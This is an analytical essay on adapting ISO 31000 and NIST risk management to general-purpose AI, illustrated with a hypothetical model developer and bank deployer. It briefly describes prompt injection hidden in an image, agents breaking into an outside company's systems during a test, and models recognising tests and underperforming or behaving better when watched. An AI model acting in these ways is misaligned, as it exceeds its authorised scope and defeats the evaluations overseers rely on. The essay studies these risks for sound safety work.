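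For outside uses, they propose contracts and monitoring after deployment. A could prohibit certain applications, study the traffic through the API and require B to declare its purpose. A declaration is easy to collect, but it records only what B plans to do. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), which looks at websites that host models, finds that intended use is the easiest for the sites' safety staff to consider. Considering potential and actual use takes foresight, monitoring in the world or the skill to appraise evidence about a system's effects, all of which require a lot of resources.

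Usage data also arrives too late for the release decision, which A has to make before anyone outside has used the new model. Logs from the previous model will help with familiar uses, but they are least informative about new abilities, where A most needs help. If A publishes the weights, it loses the API traffic altogether. It can still attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it will have trouble finding out who breaks it.

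### Where one organization's part ends

Neither company has all the relevant information, so they have to divide the work. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) propose in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* that an organization take responsibility for tasks when it has the information, capability or opportunity to do them, or substantially more of these than others in the chain. A would then test whether the model helps with weapons, and B would test whether the assistant quotes the right fees. The Berkeley profile assigns most of the expensive work to developers like A, and the expected cost to companies like B is minimal.

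The principle is sensible, but it works less well when nobody is well placed to act. Suppose A updates the model, and the assistant becomes slightly more encouraging to customers who want to borrow. Like the developer and the hospital, each company sees only half of this. The general frameworks at least prompt the two companies to talk. NIST matches its outcomes on third-party risk to controls in ISO/IEC 42001 on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities. Under those headings, A and B should agree on how to divide their duties, but it is up to them to decide who does what.

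The division becomes harder to maintain once customers change the model. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organization determines its role, such as producer, provider or customer of AI. Suppose B fine-tunes A's model, which means training it further, on old conversations with its customers. B is still A's customer, but it has also produced a model that A never tested. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, so many customers can afford to become producers. B might then pass its version to an insurance company in the same group, which would know even less about the original model.

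Aviation has a procedure for changes like this. A company making a major change to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. Minor changes get lighter treatment, and a fundamental redesign may need a completely new certificate. The procedure works because a regulator has already approved the original aircraft, so the company can compare the modified aircraft with a definite baseline.

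Williams and colleagues would start with duties on the original developer, which would have to consider how others might modify its model. Companies further down would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and they had either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to think the risk might have become unacceptable. Those companies would have to register the modified model and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it. This would spare most small firms and probably Bank B, which did not knowingly alter any safeguards, even though Williams and colleagues list accidental damage among the dangers. B would depend on a warning from A, which Williams and colleagues recommend only as voluntary guidance. The EU has tried to settle part of the matter by setting separate duties for models and systems.

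In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues list four open problems about scope. They class only one, the system boundary, as a misalignment with or challenge to established risk management. They found no standard way to list a system's components and say who is responsible for the connections between them, although some have proposed a "bill of materials" for AI. They class the other three problems (foreseeable misuse, legal categories and the involvement of affected people) as poor implementation. For misuse this seems too hopeful, because they also describe the methods for anticipating it as immature. Company A would struggle to implement a method that doesn't yet exist in usable form, although Bank B can draw on long experience of fraud.

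## Identifying risks when capabilities are not known in advance

Company A could not list every use of its model, so it listed the model's capabilities instead. That list is also incomplete, which makes risk identification, the next step of the process, harder.

### What goes into the register

In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues explain that at this step a team looks for sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the causes and consequences of those events, and any existing controls. At the waterworks, chlorine is a source, a leak is an event, corrosion is a cause and injured neighbours are a consequence. A source doesn't have to be dangerous in itself, so confusion over who may shut a valve also counts as one. The team records all this in a risk register, along with the assumptions behind the entries, the methods it used to find them and any later changes.

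Engineers have developed techniques for finding risks more thoroughly than by brainstorming. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Considering "more pressure" at a valve, for example, might lead someone to think of a burst pipe. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team considers how each component could fail. With a fault tree, the team starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, while with an event tree it works forward from one failure through the safeguards that might stop it. In scenario analysis, the team describes several plausible futures and looks for risks in each.

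Many risk identification techniques assume that the system was designed to behave in a certain way and that the team can list its parts. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for instance, looks for deviations from the design intent. If a company sells a model that can find software flaws, and a thief uses it to find one in a shop's software, the model has not deviated from that intent. The company also has no failure rates for the model's internal parts, as an engineer would for the transformers in a power grid. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of fault and event trees to a 1975 US study of reactor safety. It concludes that these methods assume people can broadly identify failures in advance, which fits language models poorly unless the methods change significantly.

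### Techniques borrowed for AI developers

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that AI developers could take from other industries. They started with IEC 31010, added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and found more than a hundred. They kept ten:

- for identification: scenario analysis, the fishbone method and risk taxonomies (sorted lists of risks);
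- for analysis: causal mapping, the Delphi technique for collecting expert forecasts, cross-impact analysis, bow tie analysis and system-theoretic process analysis;
- for evaluation: checklists and risk matrices.

Koessler and Schuett left out many techniques for hardware reliability because they expected hardware failures to matter much less in an AI catastrophe. They also thought fault and event trees too simple to use alone, since these reduce technical, economic and political factors to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events. Because they were concerned with catastrophes, their choice of techniques is weak evidence of whether HAZOP would suit a banking assistant. They warned that the ten techniques they chose would not be enough and that companies also needed to test models for dangerous capabilities.

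Some later work is about products. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that hazard analysis from safety engineering needs only minor changes for applications that use machine learning. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP and FMEA among strategies for systems built on language models. Bank B could probably use these methods, because its assistant has a purpose, a boundary and a list of parts.

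For general-purpose AI, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of parts with a list of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as run code) and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors consider what harm could follow if the system is good at something as well as if it is bad at it. This avoids HAZOP's difficulty with the thief, because the method treats competence as a possible source of risk. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. Ziosi and colleagues, who compared standards and company policies in 2025, wrote that there had been little study of how established techniques apply to frontier AI, especially for discovering new risks.

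### A fishbone for Company A

The fishbone method is simple enough to try on Company A's model. The team writes an unwanted event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, such as the model obeying an instruction hidden in a picture as a line of faint text in a photographed letter. The team then draws a bone for each category of cause and asks "how might that occur?" until the answers are no longer useful.

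| Bone | How might that occur? | And how might *that* occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learned to follow written instructions wherever they appear | Few training examples showed text in a picture that it should ignore |
| Filters | The filter checks only typed text | A built the filter before the model could read images |
| Customer's product | The product passes a letter to the model as if the user had written it | A's guide for customers doesn't mention the danger |
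| Tools | The model can look up private records | The customer gave it access to answer ordinary questions |
| Testing | No test used a picture containing instructions | Different teams tested text and images |

In an hour the team might find five items for the register, several of them unrelated to the model's capabilities. Those are useful additions because Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that company policies focus more on capabilities than on affordances and deployment. But the team could draw this diagram only because someone had already thought of the event at its head. Koessler and Schuett also note that the method misses feedback loops and other interactions between causes.

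Multimodal models, such as the one in the example, handle more than text and have hazards that a risk register for a text model would not include. A photograph of a stranger's house is harmless, and so is the question "Where is this?", but together they could help a stalker. A won't find this hazard if it tests each kind of input separately. A model that accepts text, images and sound has seven possible combinations of input, counting each kind alone. Models that produce images or speech can also imitate a real person's face or voice.

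General techniques can help identify these risks. For example, the HAZOP guideword "as well as" might lead a team to consider what happens when a model receives a picture as well as a question. But the team would first have to think of treating each kind of input as something to vary, and HAZOP does not include that step.

### The argument from emergence

All these techniques depend on people thinking of the hazard. The argument from emergence is that people sometimes can't, because the ability that creates the hazard appears only in a larger model, with no sign of it in smaller ones.

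*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) made the term "emergent ability" common. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. In one of its examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In another, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, but Google later succeeded with a much larger model, without the major design changes they had suggested.

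Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose a task has *n* steps and the model succeeds at each independently with probability *p*. A test that gives credit only for the whole task will then show a success rate of *p*ⁿ. For a task with 32 steps, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps will finish about 3% of the time, rising to 19% at 95% and 72% at 99%. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore look like the sudden appearance of an ability if the test measures only finished tasks.

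Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that on six tasks a finer measure of predictions improved even in small models that scored near chance. They doubted that metrics fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long chain of correct steps. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested two continuous metrics on multiple-choice exams and still found a tipping point when the model's loss, its average error in predicting text during training, fell below a certain level. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the later literature that careful choice of metrics removes some but not all of the irregularity.

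Whether the jump in capability is "real" matters less to a risk team, because many harms are all-or-nothing. For example, a burglar who must open 32 locks gets nothing by opening 31. If the underlying progress is smooth, a developer may get a warning by measuring partial success, but will get none if it records only finished attacks.

### How well developers can forecast abilities

Forecasting has improved, but results are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, got worse, showed no trend or changed suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. For example, a test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study and an up-and-down one in another.

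The same three researchers and two colleagues then tried a more flexible method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They trained a neural network to forecast how accuracy would change on 66 tasks. Its mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores developers could expect for a given amount of training computation, using a line that 98% of models should fall below. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the line stayed within two percentage points of that target. In mathematics, the line kept rising as training methods improved.

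These forecasts would help Company A plan, but they all predict scores on existing tests. A can use them to estimate when its model will get better at a listed ability, but not to identify abilities missing from the list. A forecast also depends on what people add to the model. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted that by early 2026, agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of the tasks in a software benchmark and state-of-the-art agents would solve 87%.

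### Unpredicted, abrupt and undetected

People use "emergent" for three problems that call for different responses. An ability is *unpredicted* if nobody forecast it before training. This mostly affects planning, because A has to choose its tests, security and staff for a model that doesn't exist yet. After training, A can still find the ability by testing the model before anyone outside is exposed to it.

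An *abrupt* ability is one that improves greatly from one model to the next. It may still be entirely predictable, just as water boils suddenly but at a known temperature. Abruptness is mainly a problem for monitoring and review. If an organization reassesses its model once a year, or installs safeguards only after a test shows they are needed, it may act too late even if it predicted the improvement.

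An ability is *undetected until use* if the model has it at release but the developer doesn't know. The ability may have developed gradually and predictably without anyone testing for it. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Wei and colleagues list a 2022 paper showing that it could reason through problems step by step without being shown examples. For about two years, users had a model with an ability that its developer had not documented. Risks are hardest to identify in this case, of the three, because the release decision relies on an incomplete risk register. Forecasts don't help much, but wider testing and user reports do, although the reports come after release.

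Testing can itself be hazardous. Koessler and Schuett suggested in 2023 that companies draw fishbone diagrams for their own test runs and consider, for example, whether the model is ever left unwatched. In July 2026, according to the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's systems. A risk register would have needed to include this behaviour before the test began.

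### The cyber ranges of 2026

Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, show how quickly a risk register can become outdated. The institute builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

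A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute believes the gains were not limited to one family of models.

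No earlier model had finished "The Last Ones", so the ability appeared abruptly when only finished attacks were counted. But the overall average of 22 steps implies that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of about 18 of the 32 steps in the seven attempts it didn't finish. A developer that counted steps could have seen progress that doesn't show up in a count of finished attacks.

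Another test shows rapid progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

Most companies already listed cyberattacks as a risk, but these results show that the details under that heading had become outdated. In April, a careful team could have written that a model sometimes takes over a simulated company network, and assumed that industrial control systems were still out of reach. A newer version of the same model made that assumption unsafe. A team that had recorded that assumption in its risk register, as good practice requires, would at least have known which entry to revise.

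### Lists and open-ended search

ISO 31000 gives a procedure for finding risks but no list of them. In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues found that most company policies instead start from a predefined set of risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST's generative AI profile lists twelve risks.

With a list of a few named dangers, a developer can build good tests for each, and outsiders can check whether it ran them. Developers can also add to the list. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a new set of alignment tests and finds the model better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies, but they warn that a taxonomy can look complete when there is no evidence to check it against, and they want developers to use several techniques together.

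Criteria for adding risks to a list can also exclude some risks. Ziosi and colleagues report that under OpenAI's policy a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Newly discovered abilities are the least likely to have a good test, so requiring measurability can exclude the risks they pose, though the requirement makes sense for a company that wants to set thresholds. A developer could keep such risks in the register without a threshold, marked as poorly understood. ISO 31000 supports this because it has teams consider the limits of their knowledge, which company policies rarely mention.

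An open-ended search for risks has no clear stopping point, and its results depend on who is searching. Incident databases help, but they cover only events that have already happened, and most rely on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attracted attention. Ziosi and colleagues class the search for unprecedented events as a challenge to established risk management. They attribute the neglect of affordances and deployment to poor implementation, which seems right, since Company A's fishbone diagram included several such causes without requiring any new science. A sensible developer would treat a list of risks as the minimum and set aside time and outside experts to look beyond it. Few companies commit to this, as the near-zero scores for seeking unknown risks showed.

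### Whether iteration is the answer

Defenders of ISO 31000 can reply that the standard already covers changing risks. It describes risk management as dynamic, because risks can emerge, change or disappear, and has teams look for signs of emerging risk. On this view, a developer that still relied on its April register after the later results would be failing to follow the standard, and the standard would not be at fault.

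This reading of the text is correct, so the general process does not assume a fixed list of hazards. However, the standard does not specify when to reassess risks. A waterworks can review its risk register every year and after any change to the plant. For Company A, an annual review would have missed most of what happened on the cyber ranges in 2026. It needs events that trigger a review, such as a new model, a new tool, a better prompting method or a sharp fall in the cost of running the model. A careful reader of ISO 31000 would think of the new model and probably the new tool, but the prompting method is less obvious because it involves no change to A's product.

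Iteration also works only while the developer can still act on what it learns. Company A can add a filter to its API the day after it finds a new hazard. If it has published the weights, it can still add the hazard to its risk register, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

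## Estimating likelihood and severity from model tests

Suppose Company A's risk register includes the risk that criminals could use its model to break into small firms' payment systems. In the next step, risk analysis, the company estimates how often this might happen and how much harm it would do.

### What the general texts ask for

Under ISO 31000, the team also considers existing controls and the uncertainty in its estimates, but it can choose its own technique. According to the 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues, the companion standard IEC 31010 allows a description in words, a score or a probability distribution, as long as the format suits the risk. An independent reviewer should check the analysis, and the team should later compare its predictions with what happened.

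Company A has no failure records for a new model, so it relies mainly on model evaluations. Many of these are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The company can run a benchmark before release, repeat it on the next model and compare the scores. Both NIST's generative AI profile and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI emphasize evaluations as a main way to analyze a model.

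Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk". The results show what a model can do, but not how often someone will use it to do harm or how bad the harm will be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as only the source of risk. A benchmark score is like a measurement of how much chlorine is in a waterworks' tank. To estimate the risk, the operators also need to know the condition of the valves and whether there is a school downwind.

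### A worked example

Suppose criminals without AI make 200 serious attempts a year to break into small firms' payment systems, and 0.5% succeed. The expected number of break-ins is the number of attempts times the chance of success, or 200 × 0.005 = 1 per year. If A's model raises the chance to 1.5%, the expected number becomes 200 × 0.015 = 3 per year. The table varies the other quantities too. All the numbers are invented.

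| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected break-ins | Loss per break-in | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | $1m | $1m |
| The same criminals use the model | 200 | 1.5% | 3 | $1m | $3m |
| 1,000 attempts by beginners, with a 0.2% chance each, are added | 1,200 | 0.42% on average | 5 | $1m | $5m |
| A's account checks keep out the criminals behind 90% of the attempts | 200 | 0.6% on average | 1.2 | $1m | $1.2m |
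| The criminals switch to larger firms, whose better defences cancel out the model's help | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | $20m | $20m |

A's model would have the same benchmark score in each of the last four rows, but the expected loss ranges from $1.2 million to $20 million. In the case with the beginners, expected break-ins rise from 1 to 5, although the average success rate is lower than it was without the model. Anyone who tracked only success rates would conclude that the model had made firms safer.

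Even the 1.5% is an estimate rather than a test result. A's benchmark might show that the model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, but somebody then has to judge how this affects a criminal's chances of hacking a real firm.

Bank B can estimate risk much more easily because it can test its assistant on real customer questions in the setting where customers will ask them. If the assistant misquotes a fee in 2 of every 1,000 test conversations, and B expects 500,000 conversations a year, it can expect about 1,000 misquoted fees and work out what they will cost. B's test result is close to a real frequency because the test resembles actual use and B knows roughly how much use there will be. Capability tests are therefore least informative about risk for the developer of a general-purpose model, especially when the concern is deliberate misuse.

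### Asking experts what a score means

One way to turn a score into a probability is to ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of this approach. In its scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, installs malware and steals data or money. The study covered only one step, creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that a group without a language model would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

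The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest of the five and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its model could solve. They then discussed and revised their estimates.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and at 40–65% with a model that could solve even the hardest tasks. Only seven experts completed all the questions, and Murray and colleagues discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

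The two groups of experts disagreed about what the benchmark measured. One group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought real malware involves many connected problems, so skill at isolated puzzles would make little difference. A more precise benchmark score would not have settled this. Murray and colleagues concluded that adding similar puzzles would not help and that researchers should design tests closer to the real activity.

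The experts also assumed that the criminals already had access to the model's full abilities. The estimates therefore leave out A's account checks and filters, which a team following ISO 31000 has to consider as existing controls.

### Modelling a whole attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) went on to model nine kinds of attack in full in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. This is the same calculation as in the worked example, except that the number of attempts is split into the first two factors.

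They also divided each attack into steps and estimated the chance of completing each one, given success at the step before. If an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time. A model that makes the easiest step certain doubles that chance to 2%, while a model that raises the hardest step to 90% brings it to 9%. A developer with such a breakdown can see which ability to test first, even if it doesn't trust the exact numbers.

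For each attack, Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly damage without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change as a model solved harder benchmark tasks. Finally, they ran Monte Carlo simulations, which draw many random combinations of the estimates, to get a range of outcomes.

The estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, took a lot of expert time because nine human experts each had to provide about 50 of them. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

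In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. The decreases in the other two scenarios may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average.

There are other reasons for caution. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed with each other more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but benchmarks also provide the least information about these quantities. The largest increase was for phishing, although neither of the study's benchmarks tests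 the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and published them so that experts could find out exactly where they disagree.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the risk from chains of failures. Assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude instead of giving exact figures, and record the assumptions behind each choice. They estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does.

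Suppose A puts these at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01. The product is 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. Further capability tests could raise the first number to at most 1, which would barely change the product. But if A has underestimated the likelihood of misuse by a factor of three, the product becomes 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. Once A has good evidence that the capability exists, it would learn more by studying attackers and safeguards than by repeating the tests.

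*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how a developer releases the model by multiplying the expected harm by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for a public API, lower for an API restricted to vetted customers and possibly above 1 for published weights. Under the paper's central assumptions, which the authors chose to illustrate the method, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public API's level to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. Even their starting figure, the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

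Some risks don't suit this kind of calculation. In their methods paper, Murray and colleagues do not claim that their approach works for diffuse effects such as labour market disruption, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to estimate clearly. The general standards are flexible enough to cover such risks because they let a team describe them in words.

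### Measuring uplift with people

Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Researchers measure it directly in human uplift studies, typically by randomly assigning participants to work on a task either with the model or with only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and comparing the results.

Suppose that 20 of 100 participants with the model complete the task, against 12 of 100 without it. The estimated uplift is 8 percentage points. But with groups this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the researchers can't rule out that the model made no difference. A more precise estimate would require more participants, and for a task in virology or hacking they would need relevant training or experience. Ziosi and colleagues note that realistic evaluations are often slow and expensive, and that in fields related to national security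 the evaluations may themselves create risks. They also find that companies often investigate uplift too little, including in cyber offence.

An uplift study can replace some of the guesswork about the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it does not estimate how many people will try or how much damage they will do. Its participants are volunteers, usually working on a safe substitute for the real task. Murray and colleagues describe related work by Righetti and Halstead that starts from hypothetical study results. For example, Righetti and Halstead suppose that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, then estimate how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker.

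On 24 November 2026, NIST released draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term used in September's executive order, and NIST's recent documents use it to cover present-day AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines SI agents as systems that can act autonomously towards a specified goal, and describes them as typically a generative model with software that gives it tools. This description would include coding agents already on sale. Another NIST draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), also applies the term to a field whose listed keywords include large language models and chatbots.

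An earlier draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, begins by observing that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Organizations that follow the AI RMF already use tests and metrics under its Measure function. By issuing separate documents on how to run such tests, NIST in effect acknowledges that the framework's general instruction to test needs supporting technical guidance.

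### Why model tests are unusual evidence

The result of a high-pressure test on a valve holds until the valve wears out. The result of a model test depends much more on how the testers ran it, so a low score may only mean that they didn't try hard enough to get a higher one.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, elicitation can fall short when testers give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small differences in prompt wording can also change the result. Anterola and colleagues report that performance on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network improved by up to 59% when testers raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt on one budget might therefore succeed on a larger one. Readers can't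 interpret a reported failure without knowing the budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

The number of attempts also matters when a model sometimes succeeds. If it completes 2 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. If criminals succeeded at the same rate against real firms, 200 attempts would lead to between 6 and 112 break-ins.

Test awareness is harder to correct for. A model that recognizes a test may perform below its ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. In both cases, the developer would underestimate the risk, and repeating the test would not help. Testers can look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

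Test results also go out of date, because a customer can connect a model to new tools and an update can change its behaviour overnight. Wisakanto and colleagues compare a modern AI system to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running, though this overstates how much a model with fixed weights can change. To account for such changes, Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continually from a system's behaviour in use. Their proposal still requires someone to judge severity by specifying how much each kind of harm matters.

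Benchmarks can also become too easy. Murray and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% on Cybench in their 2025 models. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues reported a top score of about 93% and excluded the benchmark as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The highly capable model that experts had to imagine in the pilot study more or less existed by then. A team that based its risk estimates on Cybench now needs a harder test and new expert judgments about what the new scores mean.

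### Techniques for a general step, or a step without content

Defenders of ISO 31000 can argue that all these methods are ways to carry out its analysis step. Most parts of the methods come from other fields. Nuclear engineers have long used expert judgment and event sequences, and financial firms run Monte Carlo simulations. A careful reader of the general standards would probably find these techniques in IEC 31010 and arrange for an independent review.

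The same reader would be much less likely to report results at several token budgets or check whether the model had recognized that it was being tested. Critics can therefore reply that an instruction to estimate likelihood and severity gives little guidance for a foundation model until someone supplies such methods. Without them, a developer could enter "medium" in the risk register after a short meeting and appear to have completed the step.

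The general step is useful for identifying incomplete risk analyses, so the critics go too far if they mean that it has no use. A developer that reports only benchmark scores has not finished a risk analysis under ISO 31000, because it has not estimated how often harm will occur or how severe it will be. Much of what AI companies currently publish lacks these estimates.

The defenders' position has a different weakness, because some of the techniques for filling in the step are not ready. Ziosi and colleagues find no consensus on how to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve. They class fitting test results into wider risk models as a challenge to established risk management. Practice may improve these methods, as it did in other industries, because numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures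 stay flat, its builders know they have to revise it. But Murray and colleagues point out that there is still little data linking actual harm to AI use. For many serious risks, Company A can defend only a wide range with its assumptions stated. ISO 31000 allows this, although a wide range makes the release decision harder.

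## Deciding what risk is acceptable and treating the rest

In one version of the Company A example, the model raised expected break-in losses from $1 million to $5 million a year. Under ISO 31000, the company would compare this estimate with its risk criteria and treat the risk if it is too high. The company has to write those criteria itself, because neither ISO nor NIST supplies any.

### Who sets the limit

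Under ISO 31000, each organization decides how much risk it may take to pursue its objectives. It should consider its obligations and the views of stakeholders, but the standard sets no upper limit. NIST also leaves risk tolerance to the organization, subject to legal requirements. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that NIST recommends defining risk tolerances but gives little guidance on how.

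This freedom makes sense when a company is risking its own money, but in A's case the extra $4 million in losses falls on small firms that may never have bought anything from A. If the model earns A $50 million a year, A could decide that those losses are tolerable and still follow the process. When Bank B's assistant misquotes a fee, by contrast, B pays the refund and may lose the customer, so the limit that suits B is closer to the one its customers would choose.

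NIST makes one exception. When a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it advises organizations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This is stronger than anything in ISO 31000, but the organization still judges whether a risk is catastrophic and when it has managed that risk sufficiently.

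Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the limit on acceptable risk through a democratic process, and Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate choice. Until then, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public, publish their own limits and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

### Limits in other industries

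The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours equals about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two levels, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

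These numbers are less objective than they look. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British limits for transporting dangerous substances allow a yearly chance of 1 in a million of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations allow only 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A published number doesn't settle how much risk should be accepted, but it lets outsiders see what the regulator decided and object to it.

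A developer also can't just copy a number, because each limit depends on a unit of exposure. If A allowed one catastrophe per billion conversations, and its model held a billion a day, A would be accepting a catastrophe every day. A yearly limit avoids this problem, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month limit can miss slow harms, such as a biological weapon that might take someone several years to develop.

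### Capability thresholds

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards or decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The threshold describes an ability and a possible outcome but not the outcome's probability.

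Developers have a good reason to work this way, since they can test a capability far more reliably than they can estimate a risk. But a capability threshold can be too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed to consider whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm but neglect how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict. If attackers become more numerous or defences weaken, the same threshold can become too lax even if the model doesn't change.

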